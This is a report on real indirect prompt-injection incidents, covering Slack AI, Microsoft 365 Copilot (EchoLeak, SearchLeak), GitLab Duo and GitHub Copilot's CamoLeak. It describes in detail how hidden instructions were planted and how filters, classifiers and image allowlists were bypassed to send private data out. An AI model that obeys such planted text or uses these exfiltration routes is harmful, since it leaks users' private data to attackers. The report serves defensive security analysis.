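# Injected payloads that passed through AI outputs: disclosed incidents, 2024–2026

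## What counts as an injected payload passing through an approved AI output?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into content, such as a web page, an email or a bug report, that the system will read while doing a task for someone else, and the system then follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. Without needing an account on the recruiter's system, one candidate adds a line to a CV, invisible to a human reader, that tells the model to approve it for interview.

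Security researchers call the planted text or code the payload. Many payloads have no effect because the model ignores them. A payload passes through when its effect appears in an AI output and the checks between that output and the outside world don't stop it. An AI output is anything an AI system produces that other people rely on, such as an answer, a summary, a code change or a comment.

Some related attacks fall outside this definition. Typing hostile instructions straight into a chatbot is direct prompt injection, which involves no third party's content. The definition also excludes commands that an attacker hides in a project's automatic scripts if no AI system reads them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a study of the code-hosting site GitHub, left such commands out of its count for that reason.

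### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a database command into a form field, and the database runs it. With a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the command first and passes in the visitor's text separately, so the database can never treat that text as a command.

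Language models have no equivalent, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page all enter the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how the same layers of the network process all of it. As David C summarizes it, there is only ever a "next token" inside the model.

Developers use special markers to label which text came from the user and which came from an outside tool, and they train the model to give the user's words more authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these labels work. They wrapped identical web text in different labels and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. When they ran the classifiers on planted commands, text that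 sounded like a user was classified as user text even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

But not every planted sentence works. In another of their experiments, a plain planted command succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one, and 26% against that one. Ye and colleagues attribute much of this resistance to models having learned what common attacks look like, which would leave them more vulnerable to unfamiliar wording.

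Marking off outside text and warning the model about it therefore helps, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) such measures "do not create a hard security boundary". The survey lists stronger designs under study, including external rule engines that decide which content may authorise an action. David C is more pessimistic and thinks the flaw may never be fully fixed. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges, and calls it an inherently confusable one. He advises limiting what the system can do, using safeguards that do not depend on a language model. If he is right, checks applied after the model reads the text matter at least as much as the model's own resistance.

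### One page, two texts

A human checker is at a further disadvantage if the payload is in hidden text, which the AI system receives but a person viewing the page does not see. On GitHub this is usually an HTML comment, a stretch of text between two markers that the site leaves out when it displays the page. Comments have ordinary uses. GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax* explains them to users under the heading "Hiding content with comments", and project templates use them for notes to whoever fills in the form. Most AI agents on GitHub, however, take in the raw text, comments included. As Nakibly and Babo put it, the maintainer (a person who runs the project) and the agent "read two different documents". Anyone who opens the source of a file can see the comment, but nothing on the displayed page gives them a reason to open it.

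Whether hidden text reaches a model depends on how the system fetches the page. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections, hid six instructions for AI assistants in it, and asked his own system about the bins. His text extractor dropped the instructions in an HTML comment and an image description. The other four arrived as normal page text, including one in white lettering on a white background and one in a block hidden by the page's styling. GitHub does nearly the opposite, stripping that kind of styling from user posts but leaving HTML comments in the raw text, so a defence that removes one kind of hidden text can miss another.

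An AI assistant that notices something odd in a document may still act on its hidden text. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions, an optional challenge and one more problem that existed only in the document's text layer. Both recognised that the document was peculiar but solved the invisible problem anyway. The test was harmless and the answer was correct, but a stranger's text had changed what work the assistants did.

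### Where software projects let strangers in

Most of the disclosed cases involve code, because software projects invite text from outsiders and increasingly have AI agents read it. A project keeps its code in a repository, which can be public or private. On a public repository, anyone with an account can usually file an issue, which is a bug report or request with a discussion underneath. Someone who wants to change the code submits a proposed change, called a pull request on GitHub and a merge request on GitLab, which waits until a maintainer accepts, or merges, it.

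Programs that act on a repository identify themselves with an access token, a string of characters that works like a password with specific permissions. Anyone who has the token can use those permissions. A build pipeline automatically tests, packages and releases the code, and it often holds the project's most valuable tokens, including those for publishing new versions to users.

AI agents now work at each of these places. Nakibly and Babo describe triage agents that label or sort new issues, usually unattended; review agents that comment on pull requests; agents that run inside the build pipeline with command-line access; and coding agents that take an issue and write the change. Any stranger can trigger many of these agents, for example by filing an issue.

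Agents also connect to other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for AI applications. Before MCP, each new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Now a company can write one MCP server, a small program that exposes its service as a set of tools, and any compatible assistant can call those tools to read a calendar, search a database or fetch the issues in a repository. This also creates a risk, because a connected agent can read a stranger's text through one tool and act on private material through another.

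### An invented case, from issue to release

Suppose two volunteers, Ana and Ben, maintain a small library that turns tide tables into calendar entries. A stranger files an issue reporting that the times are an hour off after the clocks change. The bug is real and well described. Below the description, in an HTML comment, the stranger asks any AI assistant working on the bug to make the installer fetch one more file from a server the stranger controls, and to describe that file as time-zone data.

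Ana reads the issue on the website, confirms the bug and hands it to a coding agent. This is the first review point, where a person or an automatic check could stop the payload before it takes effect. She would have seen the comment if she had opened the source. The agent gets the raw text. It fixes the clock error correctly, adds the download to the installer and describes both changes in a short, clear summary.

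Code scanners then check the agent's output for known kinds of vulnerability, passwords left in the text, and components listed as unsafe. GitHub runs all three checks on what its Copilot cloud agent writes, according to its *Application card* for Copilot agents. The stranger's line contains no password and names no listed component, so these scanners could easily let it through.

The agent then runs the installer to test its work. The tool it runs in can ask Ana to confirm, but she chose "always allow" some weeks ago. Even if it had asked, she would have seen a command to run the project's own installer, which is reasonable when fixing an installer.

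Ben reviews the pull request. The payload is now visible to a person for the first time, as one line of code among many, with a plausible explanation beside it. The tests pass, and he merges the request. That evening the build pipeline packages the new version and publishes it with its own token, without human review. Users install the update, and their machines fetch the stranger's file.

The payload began as an instruction hidden in prose and became code. Ana could have found the instruction, but there was no suspicious code yet to alarm her. Ben could see the code but not the instruction, which was in a comment in the issue. A check built to catch one form will not necessarily catch the other.

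Other chains are much shorter. When the AI output is a chat answer, there may be no merge or release, and the payload can take effect as soon as the answer appears.

### What "approved" can mean

Ana and Ben each approved something, but in different senses. In per-action approval, a person confirms each step before the agent takes it. For example, GitHub's command-line version of Copilot by default prompts the user before it modifies a file or runs a command that may be dangerous. GitHub calls these prompts a key safety mechanism.

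Standing permission is approval given once, in advance. Ana's "always allow" is one example and a broad access token is another. The same Copilot tool has settings that allow every action, and GitHub notes that people who use its "autopilot" mode typically grant full permissions so that the agent can finish without asking. People who give standing permission approve a category of steps, possibly before the payload exists, rather than the specific harmful step.

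Acceptance can also come from a later automatic step, such as when a pipeline publishes whatever has been merged or a script acts on the label a triage agent chose. Nakibly and Babo warn that a model's verdict is "text an attacker can influence" and should never open a security gate by itself. Some products require human approval at this stage. For example, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the project's automatic workflows do not run on the agent's pull request until someone with write access approves them, and the person who asked for the change cannot approve it.

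Whoever builds or configures an AI tool mostly decides how often it asks for the user's approval. The Model Context Protocol specification says a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a tool call, which in technical standards is strong advice but not a requirement, and it leaves each application to decide how to ask. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* shows that approval rules can differ among one company's products. In the chat assistant, the user approves actions that write to GitLab. In a programmer's own editor, the user also approves terminal commands. The automated flows that run on GitLab's build machines have no human approval, and GitLab relies on an isolated environment with limited network access. GitLab doesn't list approval for reading in any of the three, which is when the hidden text gets in.

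GitLab admits that the security of chat assistants with all their tools switched on depends mainly on human approval. It bases this on the "lethal trifecta", which Simon Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, defines as access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and the ability to send information out. GitLab instead defines the third element as autonomous action without approval, so a person who clicks "yes" breaks the trifecta. Under Willison's definition, the danger remains as long as the agent can send data out, and the click helps only if the person understands what they are agreeing to. The invented case supports Willison's definition, since Ben looked at the line that did the damage and accepted it. GitHub warns that people accept wrong AI outputs partly because the mistakes are hard to detect.

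### Five questions and three grades of evidence

Asking the same five questions about each incident makes it easier to compare cases as different as a leaked chat message and a tampered software release. What did someone plant, and where? What did the AI system produce from it? Which review came between that output and the effect? Why did the review fail? What did the company or project change afterwards? The fourth question is usually the hardest to answer. A review may fail because nobody looked, because somebody looked at the wrong text, or because somebody looked and saw nothing wrong, and a fix for one of these failures may do nothing for the others.

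The evidence also falls into three grades: demonstrations, real attacks with no known harm, and real attacks with documented harm. In a demonstration, researchers carry out the attack themselves, usually on their own accounts, to prove that a weakness exists. One example is the hidden comment that made GitLab's assistant Duo leak code. A real attack is an attempt on someone else's system without permission. The destructive prompt that reached a public release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, was a real attack with no known harm. Such an attack may still have done harm, because victims do not always keep or publish the records that would show it.

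Nakibly and Babo excluded payloads that owners planted in their own repositories to test their own agents, as well as outsiders' probes that could do no damage and were recognizable as tests. They counted a probe as an attack if it sent data to an outside collection service, or if it claimed to be a test but asked the agent to run commands. They argue that from the victim's side, "a probe that succeeds is indistinguishable from an attack".

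Showing that an attack succeeded takes more than finding the injection. A planted instruction can appear on a thousand pages without any model acting on it, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as distinct events. In Ana's project, finding the comment in the issue would prove an attempt. Only the line in the installer would prove that the agent had followed the instruction, and showing harm would take evidence from users' machines.

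Press accounts often blur these grades. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* has a headline that reads like a report of a theft, but the article describes an attack that Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, showed was possible. eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak* covers the same finding under a similar headline. To tell which grade a story belongs to, a reader has to find out whose accounts the attacker used and whose data came out, usually from the researcher's own write-up or the vendor's notice.

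## How did planted messages get data out through Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot?

The first widely discussed cases, from 2024 and 2025, involved office assistants rather than coding agents. In all three demonstrations, researchers planted a message, a user asked the assistant an ordinary question, and the answer carried private data to a server the researchers controlled. Only the user looking at the answer could stop the leak.

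### How an answer on a screen can send data out

An assistant that only writes text to its own user can still leak data to a stranger, because that text can include web addresses. When a browser requests an address, the server receives all of it, including any extra text at the end, and usually logs it. If an attacker gets the assistant to write an address on the attacker's server with a password attached, anyone who requests that address sends the attacker the password.

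Chat applications turn these addresses into links and images. Assistants usually write in Markdown, a simple notation that keeps a link's visible words separate from its address, so the user may see only "click here". A link sends the data when the user clicks it, while an image sends it as soon as the browser tries to load the picture. Microsoft (2025) describes both routes in an account of its defences. Researchers also used the image route to get private code out of GitLab's assistant Duo.

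### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack is a workplace messaging service. Anyone in a company's workspace can read its public channels, but only members can read a private channel. Slack AI answers questions by searching the messages a user is allowed to read, including those in public channels the user has never joined. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security company PromptArmor, showed how a colleague could abuse this.

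The researchers first played the victim and saved an API key (a password that programs use) in a private channel with no other members. Then, as the attacker, they created a public channel, also with one member, and posted an instruction there. Slack AI was to answer anyone who asked for the key with an error message and a link for logging in again, with the key in the link's address. The attacker didn't need to know the key, because Slack AI would fill it in.

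When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search picked up both messages and the model received them together. The model answered with the false error message and the link, which would send the key to the attacker if clicked.

Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer. In this attack it cited only the victim's private channel, and the attacker's message was missing from the first page of search results. PromptArmor also planted a message that put a phishing link into a summary of a manager's messages, and that time Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. The researchers called the citations "fairly stochastic", so users could not rely on them to see whose messages had influenced an answer.

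PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It pointed out that the information in one video came from a public channel, which all members can search, and called this "intended behavior". Slack was right about who can read public messages, but its reply didn't address how a public message could change what Slack AI did with a private one.

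PromptArmor published its findings the next day, and Slack released a patch the same day. In its notice of 21 August, Slack (2024) said the attack was possible only in "very limited and specific circumstances", by someone who already had an account in the workspace. Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data and did not explain what the patch changed.

Requiring an attacker to have an account may have offered less protection than it seemed, because Slack AI had also begun to read uploaded files on 14 August. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an outsider could hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it, but had not tested this. For *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, SC Media asked Slack's owner, Salesforce, about files, but the company did not answer.

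### Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, reads a user's mail and documents to answer questions. An attacker can email a company's employees without having an account there. In *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on his security blog Embrace The Red, the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that used a single malicious email.

When the user asked Copilot about the email, Copilot followed the instructions in it and searched for other emails without asking the user first. It then wrote what it found into a link, using invisible Unicode characters that correspond to ordinary letters. Rehberger's email included an example to teach Copilot this encoding. The link looked normal, but clicking it sent the contents of the other emails to Rehberger's server. He demonstrated this with sales figures and with the one-time codes that protect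 Slack logins.

This time the hidden text was in the AI system's own answer, and the person checking that answer could not see it.

Rehberger used a link, which the user had to click, because Microsoft had already blocked the easier method. The year before, he had reported that Bing Chat, Copilot's predecessor, loaded images automatically, and Microsoft fixed it.

Rehberger reported the invisible characters on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report a day later as low severity. He objected that the trick would be more serious as part of a longer attack, and on 10 February he sent Microsoft the complete chain. Microsoft opened a case three days later. In April it asked for time until the end of May, and in mid-May it was still working on the fix. By 2 July his attack no longer worked, and *Trust No AI* (2024) also dates the fix to July. He published in late August. Microsoft did not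 answer when he asked how it had fixed the flaw, but he noticed that Copilot had stopped displaying links some months earlier.

### EchoLeak, June 2025

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found a way to make the leak automatic again. Its attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), had to get past four safeguards. Ravia (2025) explains how it did so in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

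Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injections. Aim Labs worded its email as if the instructions were for the employee who received it and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common Markdown format. At this point the researchers had an attack that needed one click, like the two from 2024.

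They then used the same notation for an image. The browser tried to load it immediately, but the Copilot page accepted images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request. The researchers sent the image request through that service, so Microsoft's own server passed the data to theirs. The last safeguard was that Copilot normally names its sources. The researchers wrote in the email that its "recipient" should never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

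Researchers call this a zero-click attack, but according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the user has to ask Copilot a question, and Copilot has to retrieve the email while looking for an answer. The user did not have to open the email or ask about it. Aim Labs made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that covered many ordinary workplace subjects, such as staff leave. The technical accounts differ from *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), which describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background.

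Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Aim Labs had reported it in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June.

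Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected and thanked Aim for reporting the flaw "before our customers were impacted". Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk until shortly before publication, but that nobody had evidence of an attack. These statements are compatible because customers can be exposed without having data stolen. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit because it worked on a widely used product, but they also report no use by attackers.

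### Why losing the click mattered

A careful Slack user could have noticed an error message where the key should have been and, on hovering over the link, an unfamiliar address with the key readable in it. The theft was harder to notice in Copilot's 2024 link because the stolen text was invisible. Rehberger pointed out that hovering over such a link shows something odd, but few people inspect a link that already looks normal. According to Reddy and Gujral, an EchoLeak victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, with no source pointing to the email.

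The click in the 2024 attacks was a weak form of review, because users thought they were only logging in again or opening a document. The AI's answer gave no sign that clicking would also send data to the attacker. Still, no data left the company until they clicked, so users who didn't click kept it safe even without understanding the attack.

When an image is used to get data out, the browser sends the data while displaying the answer, so a user who then checks every word can discover the leak but not prevent it. EchoLeak had also passed all the automatic safeguards. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no user behaviour or administrator's setting could have prevented the attack.

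Slack and similar applications fetch links in messages to show a preview, a feature called unfurling. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* warns that this can leak data without a click. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that the AI agent OpenClaw had this weakness by default when people used it through the messaging app Telegram. The preview requested the link's address as soon as the agent's message arrived. With previews off, the user had to click the link for data to leak. *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, records the same weakness in a discontinued Anthropic connector for Slack, which was separate from Slack AI.

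In ShadowLeak, another 2025 demonstration, researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent searched the inbox and then visited the attacker's web address itself, so nothing had to appear on the user's screen. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the user's browser and the employer's monitoring tools might have no record of the request because it came from the agent's own servers. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

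### What Slack and Microsoft have changed since

Slack now describes "guardrails" around its AI features. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) lists URL filtering against phishing, checks on the output, and protections against prompt injection in how Slack assembles the model's input. URL filtering is the most relevant to the 2024 attack, since it could remove the malicious link whatever the planted message said, but Slack does not explain which links it blocks. According to Slack's guide for administrators, the default content filter also aims to block prompt attacks. Administrators can turn that filter off, but the other guardrails stay on. Slack still offers citations as the way for users to verify an answer, but says only that answers "may include" them.

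Microsoft's repairs after EchoLeak included removing the overlooked kind of link, and embedded images, from incoming outside content, Reddy and Gujral report. A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by a similar route, described in *SearchLeak* (2026). The attack began with a link to Microsoft's own site that contained a search request, which Copilot carried out as if the user had typed it. The instruction arrived in place of the user's request rather than in something Copilot read, so this is not quite indirect prompt injection. Copilot's answer included an image, and the browser requested it while Copilot was still writing. Microsoft's safeguard, which would have turned the image into harmless text, ran only once the answer was complete. The request went through Bing, which was on the list of approved sites and, like the Teams service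 in EchoLeak, fetched the outside address.

SearchLeak required a click, but the user clicked before Copilot had written anything, so there was no answer to review. In its advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 6.5, and reported that it had fully fixed the flaw and that nobody had exploited it. Under the standard formula, the same flaw would score 7.5 if it didn't require a click.

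Companies can now also limit what reaches Copilot. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a data-loss-prevention rule that stops Copilot from using messages from outside the organisation, and gives EchoLeak as one reason for having it. The rule works regardless of an email's wording and covers emails that have already arrived, but it also prevents Copilot from helping with messages from customers or suppliers. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a second control, which stops malicious emails before they reach a mailbox. This keeps legitimate outside mail available to Copilot, but it depends on detecting the injection, and EchoLeak's email got past a classifier built for that purpose. Neither control would have kept SearchLeak's instruction away from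 Copilot, because it was in the link itself, which an attacker could have sent through any messaging app.

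## How did a hidden comment make GitLab Duo leak private code?

GitLab Duo, the AI assistant built into GitLab, answers questions about a project, suggests code and reviews merge requests. In 2025 it ran on Anthropic's Claude. Omer Mayraz of Legit Security planted an instruction in a public GitLab project and then, acting as the victim, asked Duo an ordinary question about one of the project's files. As the answer appeared, the victim's browser sent code from a private project to the researchers' server. Legit Security reported the attack to GitLab on 12 February 2025, a few weeks after Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft, and published it on 22 May.

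### Where the instruction could hide

Mayraz first put an instruction in a project's source code to see whether Duo would follow it, and Duo did. He then hid instructions in merge request and issue descriptions, in the comments below them, and in commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each saved change. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* reports that the instructions worked in all of these places. To give a useful answer, Duo read everything on the page, including text that strangers had written. An attacker therefore didn't need their own project and, as Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* points out, could leave a comment on someone else's.

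The researchers hid the text in several ways. GitLab displays formulas written in KaTeX, a notation that can set the colour of text, so they wrote instructions in white on a white page. They also used invisible Unicode characters, as Rehberger had done in Copilot's answers a year earlier. A third method, Base16, turns text into digits and letters that a person can see but can't read, and source code is full of similar strings.

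According to Legit Security's summary, a hidden comment was enough to make Duo leak code. In the main demonstration, though, the instruction was in a merge request's source code, in encoded form. The person looking at the merge request was the first who could have caught it, but had almost no chance. Opening the source would have exposed an HTML comment on GitHub, but here it would have shown only a meaningless string.

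### From a public project to a private one

Duo works with the access rights of whoever is asking, so when it answers one of a company's programmers, it can open the company's private projects, which a stranger can't. GitLab also let users ask Duo about a merge request without having its page open, so while a user was viewing one merge request, Duo could fetch another from a different project.

Mayraz combined the two in an instruction that told Duo to fetch the code changes from a merge request in a private project, encode them as one long string, and put that string at the end of an image address on the researchers' server. The victim had asked only about an HTML file in the public project. The leaked code came from a private iOS app that the same user was working on.

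GitLab's permission check worked correctly. Duo could read the private code because the user was entitled to read it, but nothing checked whether the user wanted Duo to fetch it. Like the GitHub MCP leak, this one combined private data, malicious instructions and a way to send the data out. Willison (2025), in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, called the Duo case another example of a "classic" image attack.

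The instruction in the demonstration gave the exact address of the private merge request, a limitation that press accounts mostly left out. A real attacker would have had to learn or guess the name of a private project, which is easier for a former contractor than for a stranger.

Duo could also read issues, including confidential ones, and Legit Security describes how the same method could expose a private report of an unfixed security flaw. A GitLab employee who opened such an issue and later asked Duo about a public project containing a hidden prompt could have unknowingly leaked the details.

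### The filter and the unfinished answer

Duo writes its answers in Markdown, which the browser turns into HTML, the language of web pages. Before displaying an answer, GitLab passed it through DOMPurify, a widely used library that removes dangerous HTML. DOMPurify mainly prevents cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in someone else's browser. By default it allows images, forms and links, since none of them is a program. It therefore let the image through, as designed, without checking where the image came from, even though an image address can carry data out.

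The chat window also showed Duo's answer before it was complete. In GitLab's *feat(DuoChat): Add default markdown renderer for streaming messages*, an earlier change to the chat window, a developer explains that the browser converts the Markdown text as it arrives and that a finished version from GitLab's server replaces it at the end. The developer was worried about appearance, because the browser could mistake a code comment in an unfinished code block for a heading and display it in large type.

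Mayraz noticed the same thing from the outside, when the style of a single word changed while Duo was writing. He realised that the browser was interpreting text before it had determined what kind of text it was. HTML that should have appeared as harmless characters could briefly become active, long enough for the browser to request an image. He found that HTML placed inside a link's visible text did this reliably.

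Two weaknesses combined to cause the leak. GitLab rendered the answer before it was complete. If it had waited, the image tag might have remained plain text. The filter also allowed images from unknown sites. If it had refused them, the tag's early activation would not have mattered. Willison's summary mentions only the first weakness, a streaming bug that could bypass the filter. Legit Security's account gives at least as much weight to the second, and GitLab's fix addressed both.

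Neither detail made any difference to the user. As with EchoLeak, the browser sent the data while displaying the answer. Waiting for the full text would have given an automatic filter a better chance, but the image would still have loaded as soon as the answer appeared. Users could have judged the request only if GitLab had shown them the image's address and asked before loading it. Chat software rarely does this, because displaying an image does not seem to need permission.

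Cutting Duo itself off from the internet would not have closed this route either, because the request came from the victim's browser.

### The variants that reached a reader

Some of Mayraz's attacks needed no image and relied on a person acting on Duo's output. In one, Duo recommended code that included a malicious JavaScript package, a ready-made component that programmers add to their projects. In another, Duo described a link to a fake login page as safe. Legit Security also lists a third, in which Duo told a reviewer that a malicious merge request was safe, but gives worked examples only for the first two.

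All three require a person to act, such as by copying the code, clicking the link or accepting the change, so that person has a chance to catch the attack before it does harm. How good that chance is depends on what they can see. An unfamiliar package name is visible in the suggested code, and a careful programmer can look it up. A link's real address appears when the user hovers over it.

The false verdict on a merge request is harder to catch because "This change looks safe" reads the same whether it is true or planted. To catch it, the reviewer would have to read the code and disagree with the assistant, but people often ask an assistant to review a change to save themselves some of that reading. The attacker writes both the code under review and, through the hidden instruction, part of the review, so a project that counts Duo as a second reviewer may have only one independent reviewer.

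These variants are less dramatic than the theft of private code. They demonstrate what Duo could be made to write, but Legit Security did not test how many programmers would have installed the package or trusted the verdict.

### What GitLab changed

GitLab's fix, merge request 52 in the project that holds Duo's interface (duo-ui), makes the chat window clean up links before displaying them. One of the test prompts has Duo read an issue and put its contents into a link to an outside site, a small-scale version of the leak. According to the release notes, GitLab (2025) exempted links to its documentation site, the customer's own GitLab installation and, as a temporary measure, gitlab.com. The change came out on 7 April 2025, nearly eight weeks after the report.

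Legit Security says the fix blocks images and forms that point to domains outside gitlab.com, and confirms that its attack stopped working. Willison notes that the list of trusted domains applies to links as well as images. The fix therefore also covers leaks that require a click, and makes it harder to lead a user to a fake login page.

A list of trusted addresses is a more reliable check than trying to recognise malicious wording, because the browser will not contact the attacker's server however the instruction is phrased or hidden. But the list cannot stop Duo from recommending a harmful package by name or calling a bad merge request safe.

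### Did the risk remain?

Accounts of GitLab's position differ. Legit Security wrote that GitLab acknowledged the prompt injection as a security issue and confirmed that it had fixed both this and the HTML weakness. *GitLab Vulnerability ‘Highlights the Double-Edged Nature of AI Assistants’* (Abdullahi, 2025) repeated this. Techzine, however, reported that GitLab had fixed the HTML problem but left the other ways of manipulating Duo's answers, and had told the researchers that it didn't consider these a security issue because they did not directly lead to unauthorised access or to running code. The researchers disagreed.

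Both versions could be true if GitLab's acknowledgement covered the attack that stole code, while its refusal covered the variants that only mislead a reader. GitLab's later actions fit that reading, since it has repeatedly treated prompt injection as a vulnerability when the result was a leak. It had also done so before Legit Security published. In March 2025, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2867* (2025) recorded a flaw in a version of Duo combined with Amazon Q, in which a specially written issue could expose a project's data.

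Ten days after Legit Security's publication, another researcher found a leak that the new filter could not stop. *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* (rogerace, 2025) showed that a comment left on a merge request could change the review that Duo wrote when somebody later asked for one. Merge requests often link to confidential issues, but outsiders can see only the address of such an issue. The planted comment made Duo look up the issue's title with the permissions of the person who had requested the review, then include the title in the review. If the project was public, anyone could then read it.

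Duo published the information on GitLab itself, so this leak used no image or outside server. The person who asked for the review could have deleted the information afterwards, but by then it was public.

Rogerace also explained why an authorised user might not notice the attack and remove the comment. The comment used a wiki-link notation that displays only a short label, so the user saw a greeting to the GitLab team. Rogerace had reported this way of hiding text before, and GitLab had closed the report as informative. He thought that was fair at the time, because the trick could only hide part of a comment from people. Once Duo was reading the comments too, the trick could also give it secret instructions.

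The leak was small. It exposed the titles of linked issues, and rogerace rated the effect on confidentiality as low. In tests without the planted comment, Duo did not look up the linked issue. The flaw had a severity score of 3.5 out of 10, and GitLab released a fix on 12 November, more than five months after the report (GitLab, 2025).

On 29 July 2026, GitLab fixed another prompt injection flaw in Duo's code review that could have given a user information from projects they had no right to see (GitLab, 2026). A GitLab employee found the flaw, which affected only versions from 19.1 onward. It scored 4.3, higher than rogerace's, partly because the attack did not depend on another person's action, whereas rogerace's needed an authorised user to ask for a review.

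### What GitLab says now

In its current documentation on Duo's guardrails, GitLab says that many features wrap outside content in tags so that the model treats it as material to work on. It adds that such safeguards "do not eliminate all vulnerabilities", which agrees with what Ye and colleagues found about labels of this kind.

GitLab's page on threats to AI agents gives two example attacks. Like Legit Security's attack, both start with instructions hidden in a public project's merge request. In the first, an agent in a programmer's editor reads the private keys on the programmer's computer and posts them in a review comment. In the second, an agent in the build pipeline does the same with the pipeline's access token. In both cases, GitLab assumes that its detection has missed the instructions.

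That detection is a newer safeguard, a scanner that looks for prompt injections in what the agents receive. The owner of a group of projects can choose whether it blocks them. On GitLab.com the default setting is "Log only", so the system records a suspected injection and lets the request continue. The record may help an investigator afterwards, but by the time anyone reads it, the answer has already appeared.

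GitLab also recommends splitting a review agent in two. One agent reads the merge request and prepares an analysis, and a second agent, which never sees the original, posts it. A planted instruction then reaches only an agent that can't post anything, which would make it harder to turn a reviewer into a general-purpose tool. The split does less to keep the review accurate, because if a hidden instruction persuades the first agent that a malicious change is safe, the second will post that conclusion. GitLab concedes that the analysis may come out "degraded or broken", which is acceptable if someone notices.

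The chat assistant on GitLab's website still reads public content from projects the user doesn't belong to, while having the user's own access to private projects. The 2025 attack relied on this combination. Private data is now harder to leak because the list of trusted addresses limits what the browser will request, and the user must approve anything the assistant writes to GitLab.

### CamoLeak: the same attack against a stronger barrier

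In June 2025, a month after publishing the Duo attack, Mayraz found a similar one in GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistant on GitHub's website. Legit Security published it in October as *CamoLeak*, with a severity score of 9.6.

Mayraz's attack on Copilot began in almost the same way, with an instruction inside an HTML comment in a pull request's description. GitHub doesn't display these comments, and the project's owner received the usual notification without the hidden text. When a different user opened the page and asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot followed the instruction. Like Duo, Copilot had the user's access to private repositories and could be made to recommend a malicious package. Mayraz also got it to put private data into a link, which leaked the data if the user clicked.

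The two cases differed in how the sites handled images. GitHub already had a browser-enforced rule against loading images from sites it doesn't own, similar to the protection GitLab had just added. In practice the rule had an exception, because developers like to show pictures from elsewhere on their projects' front pages. GitHub handles these through a relay called Camo. It replaces the outside address with a cryptographically signed Camo address, and Camo fetches the picture only if the signature is valid. An attacker can't make up a new address containing stolen data, because the signature would be wrong.

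Mayraz got around this by having GitHub sign a set of addresses in advance, one for each letter and symbol, and including them in the hidden instruction. Copilot then spelled out the private text as a row of images, and his server read it from the order in which the requests arrived. The signature check didn't catch this because it examined each request separately, and every address was genuine and contained no stolen data. The images were transparent and one pixel in size, so the user couldn't see them.

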